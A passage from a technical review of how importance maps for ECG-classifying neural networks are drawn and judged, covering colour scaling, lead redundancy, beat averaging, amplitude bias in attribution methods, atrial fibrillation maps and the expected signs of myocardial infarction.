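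Some figures colour the trace. Others use a heatmap, a grid with a row for each lead in which colour alone represents the scores. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) provides both for the same recordings. A coloured trace makes it easy to see which wave has the high scores, but it slightly overemphasises tall waves. The line up and down an R wave is much longer than the line along a flat ST segment of the same duration, so equal scores put more colour on the R wave.

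Either way, the software has to decide which score gets the strongest colour. Wagner and colleagues and Dobiczek and colleagues both computed scores with a package called Captum, which also has plotting functions. According to Meta's *Source code for captum.attr._utils.visualization*, the user can plot positive scores, negative scores, absolute values or everything, and absolute values are the default. The code then picks a ceiling and computes

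colour = score ÷ ceiling, limited to the range from −1 to 1

By default, Captum takes the largest scores that together make up 2% of the total and uses the smallest of them as the ceiling of the colour scale. This clipping is meant to stop a few extreme scores from leaving the rest of the map almost white, but the result depends heavily on how the ceiling is chosen. Suppose a map has 1,000 scores, of which one is 50, a hundred are 1 and the rest are 0. The score of 50 is a third of the total by itself, so Captum's ceiling is 50 and the hundred scores of 1 get 2% colour, which is practically invisible. A ceiling at the 99.5th percentile of the scores would be 1, and all 101 non-zero scores would get full colour.

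Dividing by a ceiling also stretches weak scores. Even if a network's output hardly depends on the ECG, its largest score still gets the deepest red. Captum warns the user when the ceiling is below 0.00001 but still draws the map.

Smoothing, which averages each score with its neighbours, makes a speckled map easier to read but less precise in time. At 100 samples per second, a five-sample average spreads a single high score at the J point over 50 ms, so the end of the QRS complex and the start of the ST segment both appear important. Neighbouring scores of +1 and −1 cancel out. *ECG-IMN* (2026) compares infarction maps at several smoothing window lengths. Its figure shows only three of the twelve leads, "for visual clarity", so a reader can't compare them with the other nine. The caption gives the three networks' predicted probabilities of infarction, which range from 0.556 to 0.945.

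### One colour scale or twelve

The ceiling can apply to the whole recording or to each lead separately. Here are invented scores for two leads of an ECG, with the colour each would get if the ceiling were simply the largest score:

| Lead and wave | Score | Colour, one scale for the recording | Colour, separate scale for each lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, R peak | 0.100 | 13% | 13% |
| V2, ST segment | 0.800 | 100% | 100% |
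| V2, T wave | 0.200 | 25% | 25% |
| aVL, R peak | 0.004 | under 1% | 40% |
| aVL, ST segment | 0.010 | 1% | 100% |
| aVL, T wave | 0.008 | 1% | 80% |

The scores in V2 add up to 1.1 and those in aVL to 0.022, so V2 has fifty times as much importance. aVL looks blank if the two leads share a colour scale, but redder than V2 if each lead has its own. A cardiologist who saw the redder version might conclude that the network had found ST changes in the side wall of the heart. Separate scales show where the scores fall within a lead, but they make it impossible to compare leads.

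A single scale for each recording still prevents comparison between patients, because an ECG whose largest score is 0.8 and one whose largest score is 0.008 both reach full red. Only a fixed ceiling for the whole study would avoid this, but many maps would then be nearly blank.

### CardioLoom's recipe

Yu and colleagues describe their display procedure for CardioLoom in unusual detail. They compute integrated gradients from an all-zero ECG, using 128 points along the path, and discard any map whose scores miss the required total by more than 15%. They show only the positive scores, in red, over the full ten seconds of eight leads (I, II and V1 to V6). The colour scale's ceiling is the 99.5th percentile of the absolute scores in that recording, so at most 0.4 of the 80 seconds of trace can exceed it. The hidden negative scores still count towards the percentile, so strong evidence against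 a diagnosis can make the evidence for it look paler.

Yu and colleagues use one colour scale for all the leads but scale each lead's waveform separately, so a reader can't judge from the picture whether an ST segment is 1 mm or 3 mm above the baseline.

Their choice of examples matters more than any of these settings. For each diagnosis, they took ECGs that the model had correctly flagged, sorted them by the model's confidence and kept up to twelve, each from a different patient. This produced 149 maps for 13 diagnoses, and clinicians chose six of them for the figure. In these six, the colour falls on ST-T abnormalities in acute infarction, on the QRS complex in bundle branch block and on pacing spikes in a paced rhythm.

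The selection leaves out missed cases, false alarms and correct answers given with low confidence. These are common for acute infarction with ST elevation, where CardioLoom's precision, the share of flagged ECGs that really have the condition, averaged about 0.50 over all levels of sensitivity. A map of a false alarm could be the most useful one for a clinician, since it might show what led to the error. Picking six maps from 149 also makes it easy to get a good-looking figure. If only a quarter of the maps for a diagnosis looked right, a set of twelve independent maps would still have a 97% chance of including at least one that did. The figure shows that CardioLoom can produce maps that agree with clinical criteria, but not how often it does.

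### Averaging over beats

Wagner and colleagues aligned heartbeats so that they could describe whole groups of patients. They located each R peak, cut out the signal from 300 ms before it to 500 ms after it, and cut the same window from the importance scores. At 100 samples per second, each beat becomes 80 samples per lead. They then combined the beats into a median beat with a matching importance map, first within a recording and then across the 100 ECGs with the highest predictions for each diagnosis. This again selects the most confident cases, although they report how many of the 100 actually had the label.

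Aligning on the R peak keeps the QRS complex sharp and blurs everything else. The PR interval varies from person to person, so P waves from different patients don't line up. For example, a network might give the tip of the P wave a score of 1 and everything around it 0 in each of three patients. If the tips come 180, 160 and 140 ms before the R peak, the median score is zero at every moment, and the P wave looks unimportant on the combined map. An average would show three faint spots of 0.33. Real scores are less concentrated than this, but blurring still lowers the combined scores for P waves and the ends of T waves. Alignment may therefore be part of the reason a map is brightest at the QRS complex.

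The fixed 800 ms window also fits some heartbeats poorly. At 120 beats per minute, R peaks are 500 ms apart, so the window includes parts of neighbouring beats. In a patient with a PR interval of 300 ms, the P wave starts before the window does. A median beat also cannot show that a network relied on an irregular rhythm.

### The lead-by-segment table

To get around the differences in timing, Wagner and colleagues also summarised the scores by part of the beat. They trained a second network to divide each ECG into 24 classes, which include points such as the R peak and the stretches between them. For every sample in every lead, this network gives a probability for each class, a method known as soft segmentation. The table entry for lead l and segment k is a weighted average of the importance scores:

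m(l, k) = sum over t of s(l, t) × p(l, t, k) ÷ sum over t of p(l, t, k)

Here s is the importance score at time t, and p is the probability that the sample belongs to segment k. Suppose four samples around the J point have scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and their probabilities of belonging to the ST segment are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The entry for the ST segment is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.2) ÷ 2.5 = 0.48. If the remaining probability belongs to the end of the QRS complex, the entry for that segment is (0.2 + 0.4) ÷ 1.5 = 0.40. A hard boundary would have assigned the highest score entirely to one of the two segments. Soft segmentation also preserves very short classes, such as peaks, which sometimes vanish when every sample is assigned to its most probable class.

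The full table has 12 × 24 = 288 entries. For left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickened left ventricle, the highest entries were the R peaks in V5, V1 and V6. One common clinical rule for this condition adds the height of the R wave in V5 to the depth of the S wave in V1. The table agrees with only the R wave half of this rule, because the S wave hardly featured. Wagner and colleagues used the same table for old infarctions and report good agreement with the clinical criteria.

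Because the entries are averages, they favour short segments. If the J point is a single sample with a score of 0.6 and the ST segment has ten samples with scores of 0.3 each, the J point ranks higher, although the ST segment has five times as much importance in total. Either ranking is acceptable, but a claim that a network "focuses on" part of the beat should specify whether it is based on average or total importance.

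Getnet and colleagues use a simpler scheme because they recorded people walking, climbing stairs and running, and movement makes the waves hard to find. They divide the time between one R peak and the next into four equal bins and label them, roughly, ST segment, T wave, P wave and PR segment. How well these labels fit depends on heart rate. At 60 beats per minute each bin lasts 250 ms, so a P wave that starts about 200 ms before the R peak falls in the fourth bin, and the "P wave" bin is mostly empty. Their network identified the activity, and the second and third bins scored highest. The QRS complex scored low, which they attribute to how little it changes with exercise. Their reference for integrated gradients was a resting ECG, shifted in time to fit each recording, so a wave that stayed the same would get little importance.

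### Ranking the leads

A lead-importance index goes further and reduces each lead to one number. Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning-based classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White electrocardiographic signals*, define one for a syndrome in which an extra strand of conducting tissue connects the atria to the ventricles. Their network works out which of 24 regions of the heart contains the strand. For each region,

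LI(lead) = sum of absolute scores in that lead ÷ sum of absolute scores in all twelve leads

with both sums taken over every moment of every correctly classified test ECG. If all leads mattered equally, each would get 8.3%. V2 came out highest overall, followed by V1 for strands on the right side and by aVR and aVL for those on the left.

The scores came from a variant of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM usually can't distinguish leads, so Ragonesi and colleagues fed the ECG to the network as an image, with time on one axis and the twelve leads on the other. The network's square filters combine neighbouring leads, so the order of the leads determines which ones are combined. When the researchers retrained the network with the leads in other orders, the ranking changed somewhat. The heart's anatomy hadn't changed, so part of the ranking reflects how they arranged the data. All 8,842 ECGs were also simulations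 of one person's heart, and the researchers caution that V2 may be prominent partly because of how that heart lies in the chest.

Researchers can also rank leads without an importance map by shuffling one lead at a time across patients and measuring how much performance falls. *MSAIC-Net* (2026) reports this test for an infarction classifier on PTB-XL. V2 again mattered most, with V3, II and V4 also high and III and aVL low. Because shuffling measures an effect on the output, it is better evidence of what the network uses than a sum of importance scores. But a lead III taken from another patient no longer fits the original patient's leads I and II, so the network is tested on recordings that no heart could produce.

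### Why credit among the limb leads is ambiguous

The six limb leads come from three electrodes, which give only two independent voltage differences. The other four leads are arithmetic:

III = II − I

aVR = −(I + II) ÷ 2

aVL = I − II ÷ 2

aVF = II − I ÷ 2

These relations between leads hold at every moment of a correctly recorded ECG, apart from differences due to rounding and filtering. A network can therefore get the information in lead III from lead III itself, from leads I and II, or from any combination of the three.

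Take a patient with an inferior infarction whose ST segment is at −0.05 mV in lead I and 0.10 mV in lead II. The equations give 0.15 mV in III. Here are three classifiers that measure the same thing, with the gradient × input scores they produce:

| Classifier | Output | Score for I | Score for II | Score for III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × III | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 10 × II − 10 × I | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
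| 5 × III + 5 × II − 5 × I | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The three classifiers agree on every possible patient, so no test of accuracy could distinguish them, and training doesn't strongly favour any one of them. Yet lead III gets all of the importance in one map and none in another. Integrated gradients from a zero reference gives the same scores. It guarantees equivalent maps only for networks that agree on *every* input, including impossible ones in which III doesn't equal II − I, so the guarantee doesn't apply to these classifiers. Blanking out lead III would eliminate the first classifier's output and leave the second's unchanged.

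All three maps correctly describe the arithmetic of their own classifier. A reader who gives that arithmetic a clinical meaning could wrongly conclude, for example, that the second classifier ignores the inferior changes in lead III. Similarly, a map that colours aVL but not I may look odd to a clinician who reads the two leads as a pair, but this does not necessarily indicate a fault in the network.

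Published rankings show how easily one can explain why a lead ranks high or low. *BEAT-Net* (2026) reports a network that gives low weight to III, aVR and aVL, and attributes this to the network having learned to skip redundant leads. Ragonesi and colleagues found aVR and aVL among the most important leads and suggest that the way these leads are wired makes subtle changes easier to detect. The networks had different tasks, and BEAT-Net's weights are internal settings rather than importance scores, so the results don't strictly conflict. But aVR contains no information that I and II don't, and training could have settled on either pattern by chance, so neither explanation is needed.

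Wagner and colleagues found signs of the problem in networks trained to measure the height of a wave in one lead. They checked what share of the importance fell in that lead. The share was notably higher when it was a chest lead, especially V1 to V3, than when it was a limb lead.

One remedy is to substitute the equations into the network and compute the slopes for leads I and II alone. For lead I, this gives

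total slope = slope for I − slope for III − ½ × slope for aVR + slope for aVL − ½ × slope for aVF

All three toy classifiers then get −10 for lead I and +10 for lead II, so their scores no longer differ. However, choosing II and III as the independent pair would give 0 for II and +10 for III. The scores now depend on the choice of pair, but at least that choice is the same for every network. CardioLoom's figures show eight leads and omit III and aVF, two of the three leads in which a clinician would look for an inferior infarction.

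Getnet and colleagues score pairs of leads instead, by checking whether the lead that departs further from the resting ECG also has the larger slope. A score near zero can mean either that the two leads are redundant or that the differences between them are irrelevant to the network, and the score doesn't show which.

### From twelve leads to a picture of the heart

Dobiczek and colleagues avoid the division among leads by adding the scores together. They use CineECG, a technique that converts a 12-lead ECG into a path through a three-dimensional model of the ventricles, which traces the average position of the electrical activity over time. At each moment t, they compute

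colour(t) = sum of the twelve leads' scores at t ÷ largest absolute value of that sum at any moment

and paint the result on the path. The sum is the same for all three toy classifiers, 1.5, so the limb-lead ambiguity disappears. So does all information about leads. If V2 scores +0.6 and aVL scores −0.6 at the same moment, the path is blank there, while a moment at which every lead scores 0.02 gets a sum of 0.24.

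The researchers compared the coloured path with markings by two experts on 20 ECGs, half of them normal. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the size of the shared region divided by the sum of the two regions' sizes, so 1 means perfect overlap. The path scored 0.56 and the ordinary 12-lead map scored 0.47. A network trained directly on the CineECG path scored 0.49, little better than the 12-lead map, and was less accurate than the 12-lead network (79% against 83%).

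The improvement in Dice score from 0.47 to 0.56 is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts marked the two displays separately, so each map was compared against different markings. For each display, the researchers also chose the explanation method, the treatment of negative scores and the colour threshold that gave the best Dice score on the same 20 cases. A map that coloured every moment would score 0.56 if the experts had marked 39% of the beat. The rank correlation between scores and markings, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was low for both displays, at 0.22 for the path and 0.18 for the 12-lead map.

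Agreement with the experts was higher when the network's prediction differed from the diagnosis (0.57) than when it matched (0.50). Dobiczek and colleagues take this to suggest that the map can locate an abnormality even when the classification is wrong. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that a sensible-looking map means a correct prediction.

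## Do the scores follow the disease or the tallest waves?

The QRS complex is the tallest part of most ECGs, and many published importance maps give it the highest scores. *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification* (2026) reports maps that place 61.4% of the importance on the QRS complex, 19.7% on the P wave and 14.2% on the T wave, and describes this as "aligning with clinical expectations". That may be right, but several explanation methods multiply the slope by the voltage, and these might give the QRS complex high scores whatever the network had learned. In the three-sample example, this multiplication alone moved the R peak from last place to first. The tendency to give tall waves high scores regardless of the diagnosis is called *amplitude bias*.

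### Four classifiers and thirteen methods

In July 2026, Gumpfer and colleagues published the broadest test of amplitude bias in ECG maps, using their four PTB-XL classifiers. They chose conditions on which a biased method would succeed in some cases and fail in others. Guidelines place the signs of AV block and ischaemia in low-amplitude parts of the beat, the PR interval and the ST segment. The signs of right and left bundle branch block are in the QRS complex, where a method that always highlights tall waves will appear accurate.

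Two cardiologists set the reference masks. The mask for AV block runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, and the mask for ischaemia runs from the end of the QRS complex to the start of the T wave. A single mask for both bundle branch blocks covers the QRS complex.

The classifiers had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.99 on ECGs kept out of training. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The researchers kept only the true positives, the ECGs a classifier had correctly flagged, and applied 13 explanation methods to each. They extracted two heartbeats from every recording and stretched or squeezed each beat to 500 time steps. In each map of importance scores, they then set negative scores to zero, divided the rest by the largest score and discarded everything below 0.05 as background noise.

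### Coverage, and what counts as chance

*Coverage* is the share of the positive importance that falls inside the mask, added up over all beats and all twelve leads:

coverage = positive importance inside the mask ÷ all positive importance

A wide mask catches a lot of importance by luck. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore also scored maps made of random numbers and used the result to rescale the others:

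normalised coverage = (coverage − random coverage) ÷ (100% − random coverage)

Chance is now 0% and perfect agreement is 100%. A negative value means the method placed less importance inside the mask than random numbers would.

For ischaemia, random maps placed 38.1% of their importance in the ST mask. LRP-ε, the version of layer-wise relevance propagation with the constant ε, placed only 4.6% there, so its normalised coverage is (4.6 − 38.1) ÷ 61.9, or about −54%. This is close to the minimum of −62%, which a map with no importance in the ST mask would get. LRP's SIGN variant placed 63.8% there, so its normalised coverage is (63.8 − 38.1) ÷ 61.9, or 41.5%.

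The researchers rank methods by their *worst case*, the lowest normalised coverage over the four conditions, because people choose a method once and then use it for whatever condition turns up. LRP-ε averages a respectable 39.4% despite its poor result for ischaemia.

Here are the normalised coverages, with each method's average correlation between the size of its scores and the size of the voltage:

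| Method | Correlation with voltage | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |
| SmoothGrad × SIGN | 0.03 | 37.7% | 22.9% | 29.4% | 28.0% |
| Gradient × SIGN | 0.08 | 47.7% | 22.8% | 60.4% | 50.5% |
| Gradient × input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 31.0% | −2.9% | 12.3% | 27.8% |
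| GradientSHAP | 0.33 | 32.6% | −5.5% | 80.9% | 75.8% |
| LRP-αβ | 0.43 | 60.8% | −6.9% | 44.5% | 93.3% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| VarGrad | −0.24 | 65.8% | 0.9% | −11.2% | 6.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
| SmoothGrad × input | 0.65 | −7.6% | −33.4% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| DeepSHAP | 0.32 | 36.9% | −37.7% | 86.9% | 90.6% |
| LRP-ε | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
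| The voltage itself | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |

Nine of the 13 methods fall below chance on at least one condition. For eight of them that condition is ischaemia, and for VarGrad it is right bundle branch block. Only the three SIGN variants and gradient × input stay above chance on every condition.

For AV block, the methods that multiply by the voltage gave more mixed results than Gumpfer and colleagues describe. They write that these methods leave the PR interval "essentially unattributed", but gradient × input placed 56.9% of its positive importance there and LRP-ε placed 50.4%, compared with 34.0% for random maps. Only integrated gradients and SmoothGrad × input fell below chance.

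The methods that did worst on ischaemia did best on the bundle branch blocks. In right bundle branch block, LRP-ε placed 97.0% of its importance on the QRS complex and integrated gradients placed 96.2%. These numbers are less impressive when compared with the last row of the table, where the researchers treated the voltage itself as an importance map, with no network involved, and 60.7% of it fell in the QRS mask for the same condition. That is close to the 61.4% in the arrhythmia paper. The match is a coincidence, since the patients and boundaries differ, but a map can evidently put about 60% of its importance on the QRS complex without reflecting any network. The arrhythmia paper also includes tests that alter the signal, which are better evidence than the percentage.

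Coverage also doesn't show where importance falls within the QRS complex. The methods that follow voltage tended to put all the importance on the tip of the R wave, while the SIGN variants spread it along the whole complex. The spread-out maps better fit criteria based on width and shape, but both kinds fall inside the mask and get full credit.

### Is wave height the whole explanation?

The correlations in the table are Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if a higher voltage always comes with a higher score and 0 if there is no such tendency. For each method and condition, Gumpfer and colleagues drew 500,000 pairs of absolute score and absolute voltage. Integrated gradients had the highest average correlation, at 0.69. The researchers concede that a high correlation partly results from how some methods calculate the score, since a score that includes the voltage as a factor tends to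 grow with it. They put more weight on the coverage for ischaemia.

Wave height can't fully explain that coverage either. A method that simply copied the voltage would have a normalised coverage of −4.8% for ischaemia, higher than seven of the 13 methods scored. LRP-ε assigns far less importance to the ST segment than a copy of the voltage would. Gradient × input follows the voltage nearly as closely as LRP-ε in the ischaemia ECGs (0.65 against 0.73), yet its coverage is above chance.

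Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient × input does better because it doesn't subtract a reference signal. That might explain why it does better than DeepSHAP, but not LRP-ε, which doesn't use a reference signal either. When integrated gradients uses a flat line at zero as its reference, subtracting it changes nothing.

For LRP-ε, a more likely cause is ε itself, since without it LRP can give the same map as gradient × input. The researchers set ε to half the standard deviation of the input, which is large. A neuron whose incoming contributions add up to z passes on only z ÷ (z + ε) of its relevance. With ε = 0.5, a neuron with z = 1.5 passes on 75% and one with z = 0.1 passes on 17%. In the first layer, the neurons that cover a nearly flat ST segment are likely to have a small z, and the SIGN variant replaces the rule for this layer. So the 4.6% may be due as much to this setting of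 ε as to multiplying by the voltage, and a smaller ε could give a quite different number.

The cutoff at 0.05 probably makes the problem worse for any method whose scores peak sharply. If a map has a score of 1 at the R peak and 0.04 at each of ten samples on the ST segment, the ST segment holds 29% of the importance before the cutoff and none after it.

The plain gradient fails on ischaemia for a reason unrelated to tall waves. Gradient × SIGN differs from the plain gradient only in the signs of its scores, which is why their correlations with the voltage are practically identical. Yet coverage for ischaemia is 32.8% for the plain gradient and 52.2% for gradient × SIGN, and the difference must come from which scores remain when the negative ones are set to zero. As with the toy classifier that detects ST depression, this step removes a depressed segment from the plain gradient's scores but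 not from those of gradient × SIGN. Most ECG papers show the plain gradient as an absolute value, which would also keep the segment, so the −8.6% applies to a version of the method that few people use.

### Masks that seem too wide

Random numbers are spread evenly across the beat, so their coverage should equal the share of the beat that the mask takes up. That coverage was 34.0% for the PR interval, 31.9% for the QRS complex and 38.1% for the ST segment. The three regions shouldn't overlap, yet these shares add up to 104% of the beat, which leaves no room for the T wave or the quiet stretch before the next beat.

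In *Unveiling AI-ECG using Generative Counterfactual XAI Framework*, Jang, Jo and colleagues (2024) report a mean heart rate of 74 beats per minute for PTB-XL, so a typical beat lasts about 810 ms.

| Region | Average length in PTB-XL | Length implied by the random score |
|---|---|---|
| PR interval | 183 ms | 275 ms |
| QRS complex | 99 ms | 258 ms |
| ST segment | 288 ms *including* the T wave | 308 ms |

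Patients with AV block have a longer PR interval, and those with bundle branch block have a wider QRS complex, but a QRS complex of 258 ms would be extreme even with bundle branch block.

The masks may really be this wide. If so, the ST mask must contain much of the T wave, and the 63.8% for the SIGN variant isn't all on the ST segment. The 4.6% for LRP-ε is evidence against this. The maps of the methods that follow voltage were bright on the T wave as well as the R peak, so a mask that included the T wave should have given LRP-ε a higher score.

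The other possibility is that the masks are narrower and the random score is too high for some reason, which would make the chance level wrong. If the ST mask took up 15% of the beat, the plain gradient's 32.8% would be well above chance, with a normalised coverage of 21%. Only DeepSHAP, at 14.7%, and LRP-ε would still fall below chance for ischaemia. The count of nine out of 13 is therefore much less certain than the gap between 4.6% and 63.8%, which doesn't depend on the chance level.

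Gumpfer and colleagues checked how sensitive the results are to the edges of the masks. They widened and narrowed each mask by 10 and 20 of the 500 time steps at both ends and recomputed the random score each time. The overall ranking held with changes of up to 10 steps. Widening the masks by 20 steps, or about 32 ms in a typical beat, raised several of the methods that follow voltage above chance in all four conditions, because the ST mask then included part of the QRS complex. LRP-ε with SIGN had the best worst-case result throughout.

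This check changes the width of a mask but not its position, even though the waves shift with heart rate. Stretching every beat to 500 steps doesn't line up the parts of the beat, because the QRS complex takes about the same time at any heart rate. If the complex ends 50 ms after the R peak, that is 25 steps after it at 60 beats per minute and 50 steps at 120. This 25-step shift is larger than the largest change in the check. Because the mask doesn't move, some importance on the QRS complex will count as ST importance in patients with a fast heart rate.

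### One network, two maps

Gumpfer and colleagues argue that methods which disagree about a single network can't all describe it equally well. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show which methods are better. Judging that requires knowing that the ischaemia classifier uses the ST segment, and they didn't test whether it does. They cite an earlier study in which the leads scored as important for the same network design were those that guidelines recommend, but that evidence also consists of importance scores.

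Some methods measure contributions to the output, while others measure sensitivity. A doctor who wants to know whether the network detected the ST elevation will learn more from a sensitivity map. This is a good practical argument for the SIGN variants, but it doesn't show that they are more faithful.

The masks don't distinguish between leads, so a map that coloured the correct stretch of aVR and nothing in V1 to V6 would score perfectly for ischaemia. The study also includes only true positives, so it can't show what the maps look like when a classifier gives a false positive.

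The confidence intervals are narrow. For LRP-ε with SIGN, the worst case of 41.5% has a 95% interval of 40.0 to 43.1%. But the interval comes from resampling the recordings, so it reflects variation between patients, not between trained networks. Each condition had only one trained network, and all the networks had the same design. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) found that maps from networks trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.65 for most methods. A second ischaemia classifier might well give different percentages.

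Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they invented SIGN. They ran every method through the same procedure and released the code, so others can check the numbers. Still, two of their decisions help SIGN. Dropping negative scores hurts the plain gradient, and ranking by the worst case gives most of the weight to ischaemia, where SIGN has the largest advantage.

### Networks trained to measure one wave

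Wagner and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the problem of not knowing what a network uses. They trained networks to output the height of a P, R or T wave, so they knew in advance which wave the map should highlight. If the map for a network that measures T waves highlights the R peak instead, the explanation method is probably at fault.

In the text of their paper, they report that only one of the four methods they compared, the plain gradient, passed in all six test cases. But in a figure caption, they describe every method as favouring the QRS complex. Both statements can be true if the plain gradient assigns a good deal of importance to the QRS complex but more to the correct wave. The caption still suggests that the plain gradient reduces the bias towards the QRS complex without eliminating it.

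The networks that measure R waves can't show whether the scores favor tall waves, because the correct wave is also the tallest. The networks that measure P and T waves are a better test, but even there some importance on the R peak could be correct. A network has to find the T wave before measuring it, and the easiest way is to look a certain time after the R peak. People with tall R waves may also tend to have tall T waves, in which case the R peak would help with the estimate.

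Unlike the study by Gumpfer and colleagues, this test doesn't assume that a disease classifier follows the guidelines, but measuring one wave is a much simpler task than diagnosis. Both studies provide evidence against methods that multiply by the voltage. They differ on the plain gradient, which passed the earlier test but fell below chance for ischaemia in the later one, though the loss of its negative scores may explain that result.

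In left ventricular hypertrophy, tall waves are themselves the sign of disease, so a map could highlight the right waves only because they are large. In Wagner and colleagues' lead-by-segment table for this condition, however, the R peak in V1 was among the highest entries. The R wave in V1 is normally small and the S wave deep, so scores that only followed voltage should have favoured the S wave. The high score for the R peak therefore seems to reflect something other than amplitude bias.

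### Maps of atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, the atria fire chaotically. Small, irregular ripples called f waves replace the P waves, and the beats come at irregular intervals. The direct signs in the shape of the trace are therefore all low in amplitude, and the remaining sign is the timing of the beats.

Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification*, computed importance scores for a network that another group had trained on more than two million Brazilian ECGs. They used 200 recordings with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal recordings, all from Chinese hospitals, and later repeated the analysis on PTB-XL with similar results. They mainly used integrated gradients, with a flat line at zero as the reference. They averaged the beats and their scores within each recording, then across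 each group.

In the recordings with atrial fibrillation, the scores were highest on the QRS complex, especially the R peak. Amplitude bias would produce this pattern for any disease, and integrated gradients followed the voltage most closely of the methods in the later comparison. The normal recordings give better evidence that the scores reflect a clinical feature. In lead V1, their scores on the P wave were strongly negative, meaning that a visible P wave counted against atrial fibrillation. The P wave is one of the smallest parts of the beat, so its height can't explain a large score.

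The maps for left bundle branch block follow a similar pattern. The QRS complex had the highest scores in patients, which fits both the diagnosis and amplitude bias. In normal recordings, T waves that pointed in the same direction as the QRS complex got clearly negative scores, which makes clinical sense because the T wave usually points the other way in left bundle branch block. But patients' own T waves had only small positive scores. Lead V1 stood out, as it should, but the typical score in V4 to V6 was close to zero, even though clinicians look for a broad, notched R wave in V5 and V6. Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned that sign, but they averaged positive and negative scores together, so the two could also have cancelled out.

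They also report that a recording's average score rises with the network's confidence in the diagnosis. This is less informative than it appears, because with integrated gradients it necessarily follows from the sum rule. Every recording has 49,152 scores, so the average is the output shifted by a constant and divided by 49,152.

Amplitude bias also makes Bender and colleagues' findings about noise harder to interpret. In several cases of atrial fibrillation that the network missed, the importance scores were concentrated on an artefact, such as a drifting baseline. They conclude that the noise drew the scores away from the relevant features. That may be so, but a drifting baseline can also produce a large voltage, and integrated gradients multiplies by the voltage, which could itself explain the high scores. In one recording, the importance fell on an artefact in V1, but the network still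 gave the correct diagnosis with a probability of about 0.90.

### The R peak as a time marker

A map that highlights the R peaks may still follow the disease. Clinicians judge whether a rhythm is irregular by the distances between R peaks, and a network that does the same has to locate those peaks. Importance on the peaks would then reflect their timing rather than their height. Bender and colleagues favour this explanation for atrial fibrillation, because the QRS complex has much the same shape with and without the disease, but they acknowledge that their maps can't show whether the network uses the shape of the R peaks or their spacing.

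Some support comes from studies that apply one method to several networks. *xECGArch* (2024) pairs a network for short-term features with one for long-term features and explains both with deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. For the same ECG with atrial fibrillation, the short-term network's map highlights the f waves and the long-term network's map highlights the R peaks. For a normal rhythm, the short-term map highlights the edges of the P waves, and the long-term map again highlights the R peaks. *Cross-domain transfer learning strategy enhances interpretability of deep learning model explanations* (2026) reports a similar split with the same method. Its maps centre on the QRS complex for networks trained on rhythm labels and on the P wave for networks trained on the shape of the waves.

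The two kinds of network produce different maps, which would be unlikely if deep Taylor decomposition only highlighted tall waves, so the R peaks in the rhythm maps probably reflect something about the networks. But these maps show example ECGs rather than averages over many patients. *xECGArch* also includes integrated gradients maps of the same recordings, and they look different. For the normal rhythm, integrated gradients highlighted only two of the 14 P waves in the short-term network's map.

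*QTcNet*, a network that estimates the QT interval corrected for heart rate, is harder to judge. Its integrated gradients maps peak at the two ends of the QT interval (the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave) and at the R peak. The R peak may score highly because the heart rate correction requires the distance between beats. Hicks and colleagues' maps for the ordinary QT interval, which needs no heart rate, fit this explanation because they highlighted only the two ends. But amplitude bias could also explain the score at the R peak, since integrated gradients can favor tall waves.

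Not every atrial fibrillation map highlights the R peak. Jang and colleagues trained a classifier on PTB-XL, and its saliency map highlighted the P wave but not the irregular rhythm. The network may have relied on the P wave, or the map may have failed to show that it used timing. Comparing this map with the one from Bender and colleagues can't show which explanation is right, because both the network and the method differ.

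Timing also matters for conditions other than rhythm disorders. The PR interval ends where the QRS complex begins, so a network that measures it for AV block needs to find the QRS complex. A network that reads the ST segment needs to find where the segment starts. In both cases some importance on the QRS complex would be legitimate, although the masks of Gumpfer and colleagues count it as a miss. Even a faithful map may therefore fall short of perfect coverage. But this doesn't make the 4.6% for ischaemia an accurate description of where the network is sensitive. The classifier needs its time marker whichever method explains it, and under the SIGN variant the same classifier had 63.8% of its importance in the ST mask.

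## In myocardial infarction, do the scores fall on the ST segment and Q waves?

Doctors call both a blocked artery and an old scar myocardial infarction, and many datasets give them the same label. A map that highlights the start of the QRS complex would explain an old scar well but a blocked artery poorly. Whether an infarction map is right therefore depends on which infarctions the network was trained on.

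### What the map should show

An acute occlusion disturbs how the ventricles recharge, so it shows in the ST segment and T wave. An old infarction changes how the ventricles activate, because dead muscle produces no voltage. The first part of the QRS complex therefore points away from the scar and appears as a Q wave in the leads that face it. If the R wave disappears, the complex becomes a single dip called a QS wave.

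| Infarction | Part of the beat | Leads |
|---|---|---|
| Acute, inferior wall | ST segment and T wave | II, III and aVF |
| Acute, front wall and partition | ST segment and T wave | V1 to V4 |
| Prior, inferior wall | Q wave | II, III and aVF |
| Prior, front wall | Q wave or QS wave | V1 to V3 |

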